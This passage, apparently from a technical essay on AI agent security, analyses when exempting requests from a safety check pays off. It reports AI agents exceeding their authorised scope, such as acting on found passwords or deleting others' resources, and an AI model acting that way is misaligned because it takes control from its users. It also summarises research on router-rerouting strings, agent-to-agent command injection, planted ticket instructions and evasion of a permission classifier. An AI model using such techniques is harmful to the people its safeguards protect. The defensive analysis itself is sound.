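Even a perfectly accurate profile is easy to overuse. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, imagines one offender in a population of N people and a screener who knows each person's exact probability, p, of being the offender. The screener tests people as they come through a checkpoint and keeps no record of whom he has tested. If he picks a given person with probability q for each test, he needs 1/q tests on average to reach that person. The average number of tests needed to find the offender is therefore the sum of p/q over everybody.

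If the screener ignores the profile and picks at random, the sum is N. If he picks people in proportion to their risk, q equals p, every term in the sum is 1, and the total is again N. Knowing the risks accurately gains him nothing over picking at random, because he keeps testing the same suspicious but innocent people. The best rule is to pick people in proportion to the square root of their risk. dabacon (2012) derives this rule in a few lines in *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*.

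For example, suppose that ten people in a group of 100 share 90% of the risk, so each of the ten is 81 times as likely to be the offender as each of the other 90. Picking people at random and picking them in proportion to their risk both take 100 tests on average. Under the square-root rule, the screener picks each of the ten only nine times as often as each of the others, and it takes 36 tests on average.

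36 is a lot better than 100, so this result is not a case for uniform screening, though people sometimes treat it as one. Press told Scientific American, in *Face Value*, that profiling would work better in a weakened form. Full exemptions do much worse under his formula. If q is zero for anyone whose risk is above zero, the term p/q is infinite, because screening will never find an offender in the exempt group.

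The result also assumes that the screener doesn't remember who has already been tested. In Press's paper, an "authoritarian" screener who lists everyone and tests each person once, in order of risk, does better still, needing between 10 and 11 tests in the example. Software can usually keep such a list or check everybody, so the square-root rule matters mainly where human attention is scarce and cases have to be sampled.

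### Trusted travellers

The best evidence for exemptions comes from studies of trusted-traveller programmes, which vet volunteers in advance and search them less. Sheldon Jacobson, who builds mathematical models of aviation security, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that scanning everyone fully makes air travel more vulnerable because it directs effort at the wrong people.

In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) worked out when this is true. They assume that the chance of catching an attacker is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the effort spent on searching him, so each additional minute of searching helps less than the one before. Suppose a checkpoint catches 60% of attackers and half the travellers join the programme. If the checkpoint halves its effort on them and spends the saved effort on everyone else, it catches about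 37% of attackers in the trusted line and 75% in the other. The break-even value of b is then about 39%, which leaves much more room for error than the shop's 5.3%.

The break-even point is this high largely because the checkpoint is poor. With the same split and the same curve, it falls to 24% for a checkpoint that already catches 90% of attackers, and to 9% for one that catches 99%. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that a programme can withstand less exploitation when the existing screening is better.

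They then let the attackers apply for trusted status too. The table below is based on 100 attackers a year trying to get through, 20 of whom would succeed if there were no programme. Vetting turns away 70% of the attackers who apply and 20% of innocent applicants. Each figure in the table is the number of attackers who get through if the planners choose the best possible reduction in searching.

| Share of the public that applies | No attackers apply | 25% apply | 50% apply | All apply |
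|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |

A figure of 20.0 means that it is best not to reduce searching at all. The programme more than halves the number of attackers who get through when it has many members and few of the applicants are attackers. It doesn't help when members are few and attackers are many, and reducing searches anyway would let more attackers through. Better vetting would help. If it turned away 90% of attackers and only 10% of innocent applicants, the bottom right figure would be 13.3.

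These results come from a model. Jackson and colleagues had no public data on how well real checkpoints work, and they picked a range of values for everything else. Still, the model is a fair test of the principle that an exemption can improve security even when some attackers get in, and the results support it.

It comes with conditions that defenders of trusted lanes tend to leave out. The checkpoint has to take the effort it saves on trusted travellers and spend it on checking everyone else. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) repeats this requirement. The model also keeps at least a quarter of the normal search effort for trusted travellers, because an attacker might trick or force an honest member into carrying something. The shop's staff lane has no check at all, so it is outside the range that the study considered safe enough to model.

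### From airports to software

Some of the airport assumptions fit an agent system better than an airport. Martonosi and Barnett doubted that a terrorist group has an unlimited supply of members, but someone can open many customer accounts for almost nothing. If a classifier wrongly trusts 2% of new accounts, someone who opens 50 has a 64% chance of getting at least one trusted account, provided the classifier rates them independently. A shop can reduce this advantage by linking accounts that share a card or delivery address, much as an intelligence service does when it knows a suspect's friends.

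Classifications are also more stable in software. An airport score depended partly on who else was on the flight, so the simulated group needed several trial runs. A rule in a configuration file produces the same result every time, so one trial is enough. The result is often visible too, because an exempt request comes back sooner or without a question. Jackson and colleagues expected trusted travellers to carry credentials tied to their bodies, such as fingerprints, so that nobody else could use them. But anyone who copies the billing agent's key can use it.

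The risk of being caught deters a fraudster much less than it deters a terrorist, because a fraudster whose request fails loses perhaps a minute, while a terrorist caught with a bomb doesn't get a second try. But an attacker who holds one valuable stolen login and expects the shop to cancel it after the first refusal may well behave like the cautious terrorist in Martonosi and Barnett's example.

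The biggest difference is that airports exempt people to save staff and floor space, while a program that compares a refund with an order has almost no queue. Exempting half the requests therefore doesn't make the program better at judging the other half. The trusted-traveller studies apply to the shop's human reviewer, and perhaps to a slow and expensive model used as a check, but not to simple rules.

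### Refunds of $10 and $10,000

So far every successful attack has counted the same. Let L_b be the loss from a successful attack on the bypass path and L_g the loss from one elsewhere, and suppose that attackers ask for the same sums whether or not the exemption exists. The expected loss per attack with the exemption is

b × m_b × L_b + (1 − b) × m_g × L_g

Without the exemption, m_u takes the place of both miss rates. As long as m_b is above m_u, the exemption is cheaper only if

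b / (1 − b) < (m_u − m_g) × L_g / ((m_b − m_u) × L_b)

This gives the same answer as before when the losses are equal, but unequal losses can change the answer greatly, even though the miss rates are still 10%, 5% and 100%.

| Refund in the lane | Refund elsewhere | Exemption is cheaper if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,000 | 98% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 5.3% |
| $10,000 | $10 | about 1 in 18,000 |

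Exempting $10 refunds from review is worthwhile even if nearly every attacker finds the exemption, because it frees the reviewer to look at $10,000 refunds. The dollar limit has to apply to the total as well as to each request, since a thousand $10 refunds come to $10,000. The system must therefore count the exempt refunds, so they are not wholly exempt from checking.

The last row is the most worrying because it is closer to how people usually grant trust. Designers exempt senior staff and internal systems, which have the largest permissions. No organization could show that fewer than one attack in 18,000 comes through such an exemption, because that would require records of many thousands of attacks by people who knew about the exemption.

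The comparison also leaves out honest requests that the check refuses by mistake, which are often the real reason for an exemption. Suppose staff make 20,000 honest refund requests a year, the check wrongly refuses 2% of them, and each mistake costs $5 in staff time to sort out. The exemption then saves $2,000 a year. If the shop faces 100 attacks a year and b is 30%, the exemption lets through 33.5 attacks instead of 10. If each attack costs $10, the additional 23.5 cost $235 a year and the exemption is worthwhile. If each costs $10,000, they cost $235,000, far more than the exemption saves.

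### The argument for uniformity, premise by premise

The case for checking every request the same way depends on three premises: the shop can't keep b low, the effort an exemption saves brings little benefit, and an attack in the exempt lane does as much harm as one elsewhere. These premises don't all hold everywhere, so it is better to test them on each route than to argue about exemptions in general.

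**The shop can't keep b low.** This is true of staff and the billing agent, since both pass on instructions that outsiders can write into tickets and invoices. The next section covers how attackers raise b. The shop can keep b low for a program that reads nothing from outside and sends the same fixed request every night, assuming that nobody can alter the program or copy its credentials. But a check can also approve an unvarying request without trouble, so exempting it gains very little, and the same tends to be true of other routes where b is naturally low.

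**The effort saved improves the remaining checks very little.** This premise is plainly right for a check made of rules, but probably wrong for a human reviewer. If exempting staff makes a rule-based check on customers no better, m_g equals m_u and the break-even point is zero, so any attack that gets into the exempt lane is a loss with no offsetting gain. A human reviewer with 240 refunds to look at in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, or four if the shop exempts half of them. On the curve that Jackson and colleagues use, cutting a miss rate from 10% to 5% takes 30% more effort per request, which the shop could get by exempting 23% of its traffic. This works only if the reviewer spends the saved time on the remaining refunds. If the shop cuts her hours instead, m_g doesn't change and the break-even point is again zero.

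The 5.3% break-even point assumes that an attack in the exempt lane does as much harm as one elsewhere. An attack does less harm in a lane limited to small sums, so the exemption may be worth having there. In the staff lane, an attack is likely to do more harm. If a fraudulent staff refund typically costs $500 and a fraudulent customer refund costs $100, the break-even point drops to 1.1%.

All three tests weigh against the staff lane. They give more support to a different exemption, in which every refund is still checked against the rules but small ones skip the reviewer. This arrangement is a cascade, and a later section covers its arithmetic.

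A fourth option is to spend the money on the check that everyone meets, which Martonosi and Barnett found has the most leverage. In their model, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly the catch rate of the basic search, plus the chance of flagging him times the additional catch rate of the thorough search. Raising the basic search's catch rate by five percentage points adds five points to the total, provided the thorough search improves by as much. If the thorough search adds 30 points to the catch rate, raising the chance of flagging an attacker by five points adds only 1.5 points to the total. They acknowledge that the two improvements may not cost the same. Still, a shop considering a better trust classifier should first ask how much the same money would improve its refund policy.

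### One check that fails everywhere at once

Engineers reasonably object that if every request depends on one check, a mistake in that check exposes them all. If someone types a limit of $5,000 instead of $500, for example, the wrong limit applies to every request. With several paths, they argue, a fault in one doesn't affect the others.

The bypass path has no check of its own that would keep working if the shared check failed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared check is broken and lets everything through. With the hypothetical values from earlier, this raises the success rate of attacks against the uniform design from 10% to 10.9%. With an exemption and b at 5%, it raises the rate from about 9.8% to 10.7%. The exemption gives almost no protection against a broken check, because nearly all the traffic outside the bypass path still depends on that check, and the traffic on the bypass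 path was already unprotected.

If every request has to pass two different checks, each can catch attacks that the other misses. If each check misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. Mistakes are rarely fully independent, particularly when the same people write both checks, so the real figure will be between 1% and 10%. Giving staff one check and customers another weakens protection, because an attacker who can choose between them will choose the weaker one.

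A single check is also easier to repair. OpenClaw's developers had to fix the same assumption about local callers in one component after another. A wrong limit in a shared policy affects everybody, but it needs only one correction.

The objection is more convincing about outages. If the check stops running and the harness refuses whatever it can't check, no one gets a refund, and an exemption would at least let the staff keep working. The risk of an outage is a reason to run a second copy of the check. It could also justify an emergency procedure that a named person has to switch on and that switches off automatically after an hour. A permanent exemption would cover the few hours when the check is down, but attackers could find it at any time of year.

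## Judging the evidence on which trust is granted

An exemption is worthwhile only while b, the chance that an attack skips the check, stays low. Attackers raise b by supplying whatever evidence the trust classifier accepts, so a designer needs to know what each trust signal proves and who can influence it. Signals differ a lot in how easily an attacker can supply them, since stealing a key takes some effort but anyone can type "I'm the manager".

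### A genuine login with somebody else's instructions

Verified identity is the best of the usual signals. A password, key or signature shows that the session or program sending a request holds a particular credential. An attacker can steal the credential, or find a system that accepts a claim of identity without checking who made it. OpenClaw had the second weakness, which let a local program forge a proxy's identity details. The general fix is to make the proxy prove its own identity too, for example by signing the details it passes on.

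Even a perfect login doesn't stop a user from misusing a program's permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code. As EPFL, a Swiss university, retells it, customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory, for his debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler, rather than the customer, could write to that file. It could, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

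The access check worked as designed, and nobody had stolen a password. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, trace the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the system. The compiler's request to open a file didn't show which authority it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a file reference that includes permission to use the file. A customer without permission to use the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

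The shop's support agent has much the same problem as the compiler, but in a harder form. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also chose the harmful file name, so checking his permissions instead of the compiler's would have stopped him. In the shop, the employee who opens ticket 4417 is honest and her session is genuine, but her permissions may well cover the refund requested in the ticket's hidden paragraph, so checking them might not stop it.

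A capability helps here only if it covers less than her whole job. When she opens the ticket, the harness could permit the agent to refund that one order to the card used to pay for it, and to do nothing else until the task ends. The customer might still talk the agent into an undeserved refund on his own order, but he couldn't affect anyone else's order.

Identity is a sound basis for setting refund limits, such as $500 for staff and $100 for customers, and for recording who is responsible. It is very weak evidence of whether a particular refund is right.

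### Network location

Companies used to treat requests from inside their own network as safe. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, Special Publication 800-207 from the US standards agency, attributes the move away from this to remote users, employees' own devices, and cloud services outside any network the company owns. Location had been a rough sign that a request came from one of the company's people on one of its machines, but these changes made it unreliable. Under NIST's model, a system therefore grants no implicit trust to a user account or device based solely on its location or on who owns it. The system authenticates and authorises both the user and the device before it opens a session.

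Checking an agent only at the start of a session is not enough, because the agent can pick up new instructions whenever it reads something.

An attacker can fake a location by getting a program onto an inside machine, or by getting something already inside to pass on requests. In the OpenClaw cases, the user's own browser and a reverse proxy both passed on requests this way. Agents add another way, because a support agent on the shop's network that reads customers' tickets is an inside machine that takes in text from outside.

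Location is still useful for keeping callers out. If the refund tool accepts connections only from the shop's own servers, fewer people can reach it. The requests that arrive should go through the same check as before. An unusual location is also a fair reason to ask for a second proof of identity.

### Claimed role and purpose

What requesters say about themselves is the easiest evidence to fake. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had posed as employees of a legitimate security firm when giving tasks to its Claude model. Real security testers make similar requests in similar words, so a system that refuses everyone who claims to work for a security firm will turn away honest customers.

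Purpose is harder to verify than role. A company can confirm that someone works for a security firm, but a genuine tester may still attack a system whose owner never agreed to a test. The evidence that matters is the owner's consent, which the harness can look up in its own records. (The section on varying the depth of checking covers access programmes for verified professionals.)

A claim is safe to act on when it reduces what the sender can do. If a staff member says she only wants to look up orders today, the harness can withdraw the refund tool for that session. Someone who lies about this gains nothing. Any other signal that the sender controls should likewise be used only to add restrictions.

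### Wording, and the research on routers

Some designs use a model to classify requests by whether they look harmless. The most similar well-studied system is a router, a program that sends each question to either an expensive strong model or a cheap weak one. A router estimates a question's difficulty rather than its trustworthiness, but it also bases its choice on text that the sender wrote.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked four open-source routers, which they had set to send about half of all questions to the strong model. They used an automated search to find short strings of odd-looking text that raised a router's estimate of a question's difficulty, then put the same string in front of every question.

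When the attacker knew how the router worked, the string moved 73% to 100% of the weak model's questions to the strong model, depending on the router and the type of question. It moved none the other way. The string had much less effect on the models than on the routers, so it did little harm to the answers. On school maths, where the strong model was much better, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

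Shafran and colleagues also tried strings on routers they hadn't tuned them for. With a string tailored to each question, success ranged from 11% to 100% across 36 combinations of routers and question sets, with a median of 74%. Commercial routers varied just as much:

- On Unify, the strings moved 79 to 91% of the questions meant for the weak model and raised the bill by a factor of 1.7.
- On NotDiamond, they moved only 15 to 21%, though this router already sent 82% of unaltered questions to the strong model.
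- On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, while others had no effect.

The OpenRouter result shows that estimating b from a small sample of attacks can be misleading. A tester who tried five of the 40 strings at random would have about a one in four chance of finding none that worked.

An obvious defence is to block text that looks unnatural. Shafran and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model, and a filter based on it caught 97% of altered questions with a false-alarm rate of 3%. They then changed the search to prefer ordinary-looking strings. In the same test, the filter caught none of the altered questions, and the new strings still moved 51 to 100% of questions across the routers. (The section on testing returns to attacks that adapt to a filter.)

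Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, repeated the attack on the same four routers and added two aims: sending questions to the weaker model, and sending harmful requests to it because it refuses fewer of them. They also varied what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the router's internal workings. In the gray-box setting, he sees only its scores. In the box-free setting, he has no access to either and has a language model write a prefix based on typical questions.

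The table gives success rates, with the gray-box figure first and the box-free figure second. The first two results columns are for maths questions.

| Type of router | Up to the stronger model | Down to the weaker model | Harmful requests, down to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 99% / 90% | 74% / 39% | 23% / 14% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% / 63% | 95% / 77% | 92% / 63% |
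| Similarity to past questions | 90% / 79% | 71% / 18% | 45% / 10% |
| Language model | 86% / 41% | 10% / 30% | 9% / 36% |

The white-box attack worked directly only on the language-model router, with success rates of 69%, 9% and 6%. The box-free figures probably overstate the attack's success, since Zhang and colleagues chose the typical questions with the help of the same four routers they then attacked. At its most effective, the attack on harmful requests raised the share that got a harmful answer from 43% to 73%.

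Their proposed defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small text model that screens questions before they reach the router. It pairs each new question with four known normal ones and classifies each pair as the same kind or different. If most comparisons suggest an attack, it blocks the question. Zhang and colleagues trained it on pairs drawn from about 11,500 simple questions, with and without attack strings. In the main tests it detected nearly every attack, with an average false-alarm rate below 2.5%, and took nine milliseconds per question.

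However, the guard was right on only 96% of 11,421 harmless but complex questions, so it would have blocked about one in 25. When an attacker with full knowledge tuned strings against both the guard and the router, 26 to 32% of attacks still succeeded. The shop's break-even value for b was 5.3%, so a filter that left b at 26% would be far too weak for its trusted lane.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a majority vote among all four routers, and the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Adding three similar classifiers to a weak trust classifier is therefore unlikely to help much.

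### From difficulty to trust

Neither study tested a trust classifier, so these rates don't estimate b for one. But a trust classifier that reads the sender's text has the same weakness, because the sender partly controls its decision. A disguise that works once may work on many requests, and an attacker can develop it on his own system, where the shop will never see the failed attempts.

The direction of the attack is a less exact parallel. Odd text tends to make a question look harder, which helps someone who wants the stronger, more expensive model but may expose someone who wants a request to look routine. In the table, pushing requests down to the weaker model was usually harder than pushing them up to the stronger one, and two of the attacks on the language-model router barely worked. This reassures me only a little, because one router sent the weaker model 92% of the harmful requests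 that should have gone to the stronger one.

A router also has to judge a request's difficulty from its text, because it has no other information. A decision about a refund can use the order, the card and the amount, which come from the shop's own database. Where such facts exist, wording is a poor substitute for them. The shop can safely use suspicious wording as a reason to send a request to the reviewer, but it shouldn't let a request skip review because the wording is reassuring.

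### Past behaviour

A clean record is better evidence than a claim because it takes time to build. SecurityWeek's *NIST's Zero Trust Taxonomy Introduces Components, Threats and Migration Routes* describes two kinds of algorithm for evaluating requests. A "singular" algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is fast but can miss an attack that stays within the user's normal role. A "contextual" algorithm also considers recent activity, so it is more likely to detect stolen credentials if they are used in an unusual way. Using history to lower suspicion, as a trusted lane does, is much riskier than using it to raise suspicion, as the contextual algorithm does.

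Suppose an account has made 300 refund requests, all of them honest. By a standard rule of thumb, the shop can be 95% confident that the account's rate of bad requests is below 3/300, or 1%. But this holds only if later requests resemble the earlier ones, and an attacker who builds up a good record plans to make them different.

The protection therefore depends on how much the record costs to build. If the shop trusts customers after ten honest orders, and each order costs an attacker $3 in delivery charges, he pays $30 to skip the check. A $400 refund would more than cover that. With a total limit of $25 on unchecked refunds, he would lose money, but the limit wouldn't stop someone who steals an established account and gets its record for free.

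Shafran and colleagues considered a related defence for routers, which is to watch for users whose questions go to the strong model unusually often. They note that this works badly until the system has enough data on a user, and that an attacker can open a new account for each question. New accounts should therefore start with the strictest treatment.

Even if the billing agent has handled thousands of ordinary invoices correctly, that record is weak evidence of how it will handle an invoice written to mislead it. If the shop replaces the model inside the agent, the old record is of a different program's work.

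### Another agent's word

When the billing agent tells the support agent that a refund is approved, it may only be following an instruction in an invoice it read. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such messages by giving 18 models control of an agent with command-line access and trying to make each one run a harmful program. The instruction to run it came from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from a second agent that had read such a document.

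| Source of the instruction | Models that complied at least once | Share of prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94%) | about 74% |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83%) | about 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

The middle column counts a model as failing if it complied even once in up to 18 runs (six prompts with up to three runs each). The last column adds up the prompt-by-prompt results, and the gap between user and agent is about the same size there, though neither figure is near 100%.

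The paper's best-known finding is that models that refused requests from a user or a document complied when another agent asked. It is based on three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, which had resisted the document, and Llama 4, which had resisted both the document and the user. The results by prompt give it some further support. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with one of the six prompts from a user, one from a document and four from another agent. But Magistral Medium complied with more prompts from a document (six) than from an agent (four), so the effect isn't universal.

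Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to requests from other agents. That may be right, but the experiment changed more than the source of the command. The user and document prompts added pushy instructions around the command, while the calling agent passed on only the command itself. The receiving agent's standing instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Some models may have been reacting to the pushy wording, so its absence may explain part of the difference. Either way, the second agent did not work as a check on the first.

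Limiting the tool helped more than the model's judgement did. In a follow-up with three models, the receiving agent had only a tool for testing network connections. The attack through another agent failed on all three, because the receiving agent extracted the network address and dropped the rest. The attacks through a user or document still worked, and so did the attack through another agent once the tool had an option for running other programs. The fix is a tool that accepts only a single address and has no option for running other programs.

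These models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in how people build these systems. It reports that sub-agents typically carry out instructions from the agent above them without independently verifying them. An attacker who compromises one agent doesn't need access to the channels between agents, because the compromised agent spreads the attacker's instructions through its normal messages.

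*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes a different attack, in which someone alters messages in transit between agents without compromising any agent. Signing each message stops this attack but not the first, since a compromised agent will sign whatever it sends. Signatures also help only if something verifies them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns of systems that take an agent's identity from an editable name field, and of dashboards that display the name without checking a signature.

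*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong that sorts trust between agents into brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Constraint differs from the others because a limit on what an agent can do protects the shop even if the agent is compromised. An endorsement is safest as a condition in addition to the check. The shop can hold a refund if the billing agent objects, but the refund still goes through the check if the billing agent approves.

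### Labels kept outside the model

Software outside the model attaches a provenance label to a piece of data to record where it came from. When the harness fetches a ticket, it labels the text as coming from a customer. The customer's wording can sway a trust classifier that reads the ticket, but it can't change the label, because the labelling code never interprets the text.

*Agenra* gives each value a label with three parts: a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C and a trust flag t. When an operation combines two values, the label of the result is

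(max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

The last term means that the result counts as trusted only if both inputs are trusted. So a refund request that draws on a trusted order record and an untrusted ticket is untrusted.

Nearly everything the support agent does draws on a ticket, so a rule that blocked all untrusted requests would stop it from working. Labels are more useful on individual arguments. For example, the shop can require the card number to come from the order record, but accept an amount from the ticket and check it against the order. The section on building the check describes systems that enforce such rules.

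The main limit of a label is that it shows where data came from, not whether the data is true or safe. *Agenra* acknowledges that a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote. The shop's customer lookup is its own tool, but the record it returns may contain the note that a customer typed two years ago. Labeling each field by who can write to it is better than labeling everything by the tool that fetched it. Even then, an authoritative source can be wrong. If someone compromises a staff directory, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and send the report to the wrong address.

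Steps that clean data need particular care. In one *Agenra* example, an agent could email a report only if the text came from a tool that removes confidential fields. The rule checked only the last tool to handle the text, so an attacker's text passed if it had gone through that tool. A second rule, which checked where the tool's input came from, blocked the attacker's text and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the steps.

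### The signals in order

The table ranks the signals from hardest to easiest for a sender to influence. The order is a judgement and may differ between systems. For example, past behaviour belongs lower in a system where new accounts are free and a few days of good conduct are enough to earn trust.

| Signal | What it shows | How a sender can influence it | Safe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance label | Which source the data came from | Write text that a trusted source will return | Restrict which data can fill each argument |
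| Verified identity | Which credential the sender holds | Steal the credential, or plant instructions in something its holder's agent will read | Set limits and record responsibility |
| Past behaviour | How the account has acted so far | Behave well for a while, or take over an old account | Add checks when the pattern changes |
| Network location | Where the last leg of the connection began | Send the request through a browser, proxy or agent already inside | Reduce the number of possible callers |
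| Another agent's endorsement | That the agent produced the message, if it is signed | Write something that the agent reads | Hold a request when the agent objects |
| Wording | How the request reads | Rewrite it until it passes | Send suspicious requests for review |
| Claimed role or purpose | Only that the sender made the claim | Type it | Remove permissions the sender says he doesn't need |

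## A worked review: the permission tiers of Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code combines the two designs. Some actions run unchecked because of the tool they use or the file they change, and the rest go to a model that judges whether the user authorised them. Anthropic has published the rules and its own error rates, and outside researchers have tested the system. A reviewer can therefore use measured figures in the break-even formula instead of invented ones.

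Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. Willison (2026) reported its release on 24 March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Until then, users tired of approving every action could turn the prompts off or put the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach.

### Which actions skip the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three tiers.

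| Tier | Actions | Check before they run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own rules allow | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and starting subagents | Two-stage classifier |

Tiers 1 and 2 are bypass paths. The rules that sort actions into tiers make up the trust classifier, which is separate from the tier 3 model that Anthropic calls "the classifier". Anthropic's reasons for tier 2 are that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a check and that users can review edits later through version control, which records changes to a project's files.

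In tier 3, the first stage of the classifier answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, a second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. The second stage reviews only blocked actions, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

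The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removes tool output, where prompt injections usually arrive. A separate probe scans tool output and adds a warning for the agent if it finds something suspicious. In the shop, a check built this way would not receive the paragraph hidden in ticket 4417.

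Removing all this hides some useful information from the classifier. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic also tried including the prose and tool output, but the classifier then missed more actions that went too far. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

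### Broad allow rules and subagents

The user's own rules are the riskiest part of tier 1. People write them in manual mode to stop the prompts, and a rule that allows any Python command allows anything a Python program can do. So when a user enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code. These include rules that allow every shell command, every use of an interpreter such as Python, or a package manager's "run" commands. If these rules stayed active, the commands that can do the most damage would skip the classifier.

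Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete. Exemptions also need to be reviewed together, because one can widen another. If a rule allows a command that runs project files, the agent can change what the command does by editing those files, and tier 2 lets it edit them without a check.

Handoffs need a check for a different reason. When Claude Code delegates part of a task to a subagent, the subagent has its own conversation, in which the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Everything in that instruction therefore looks authorised. Lupinacci and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that accepted commands from other agents. To address this, the classifier reviews the task before the handoff, while the user's request is still in the record.

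It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. It can refuse the task before the handoff, but at the end it can only attach a warning to the results. That is a weaker control, though the main agent's next actions still go through the three tiers.

### Anthropic's own error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
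|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 calls to 40, and in exchange it lets more harmful actions through. (The section on varying the depth of checking covers the general arithmetic of this trade.)

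The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Wording was a weak trust signal in the router studies because attackers could shape it, but here it failed without any attempt at deception.

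### A stress test with vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. They wrote 128 prompts for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much a mistake would matter. A fixed rule determined which targets each prompt authorised, such as the user's own jobs for one ticket. Similar targets that belonged to other people or other tickets were off limits.

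Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were harmful, meaning they went beyond the authorised targets. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81.0%. Claude Opus judged which actions were harmful, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were tier 2 file edits, which the classifier never received. The paper's counts give every value in the break-even formula for the design as tested.

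| Symbol | Meaning in this test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Harmful actions that were tier 2 edits | 51 of 142, or 35.9% |
| m_b | Miss rate on those edits | 100% |
| m_g | Miss rate on harmful actions that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91, or 70.3% |

The exempt edits account for 35.9 percentage points of the overall miss rate, and the classifier's mistakes account for the other 45.1. The classifier would probably have missed many of the 51 exempt edits even if it had checked them, so the exemption isn't responsible for all of those misses.

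| Design | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| As tested | 115 (81%) |
| Classifier also reviews edits, with the same miss rate | about 100 (70%) |
| Edits stay exempt, and the classifier makes no mistakes | 51 (36%) |

Ending the exemption would have stopped about 15 more harmful actions, assuming the classifier judges edits as well as it judges commands, so most of the loss in this test is due to the classifier. The exemption would matter more with a better classifier. If the classifier missed only 17% of the harmful actions it reviewed and b stayed the same, auto mode would still miss 47% of all harmful actions, compared with 17% if the classifier also reviewed edits. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern at airports.

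The exemption can't improve security. The classifier, like the shop's rule-based check, doesn't get better by reviewing fewer calls, so the break-even value of b is zero. For the exemption to break even at 35.9%, reviewing edits as well would have to raise the classifier's miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%, and there is no obvious reason it would.

The exemption saves time and avoids wrong refusals. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed, or 31.9%. At that rate it would also have blocked about 13 of the 42 safe edits, so in this test the exemption avoided those refusals but let through about 15 more harmful edits. That trade is reasonable if a harmful edit takes a minute to undo, but very bad if the edit cancels a colleague's week-long job.

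### One job with most of the exempt harm

Of the 51 harmful edits, 49 came from the job of deleting stored files. In that job b was 58%, compared with 3% in the other three jobs together. The agent often couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, so it edited a file in the project folder that listed the stored objects. The previous sections treated b as something that attackers raise, but here a missing tool raised it without anyone trying to get around the classifier.

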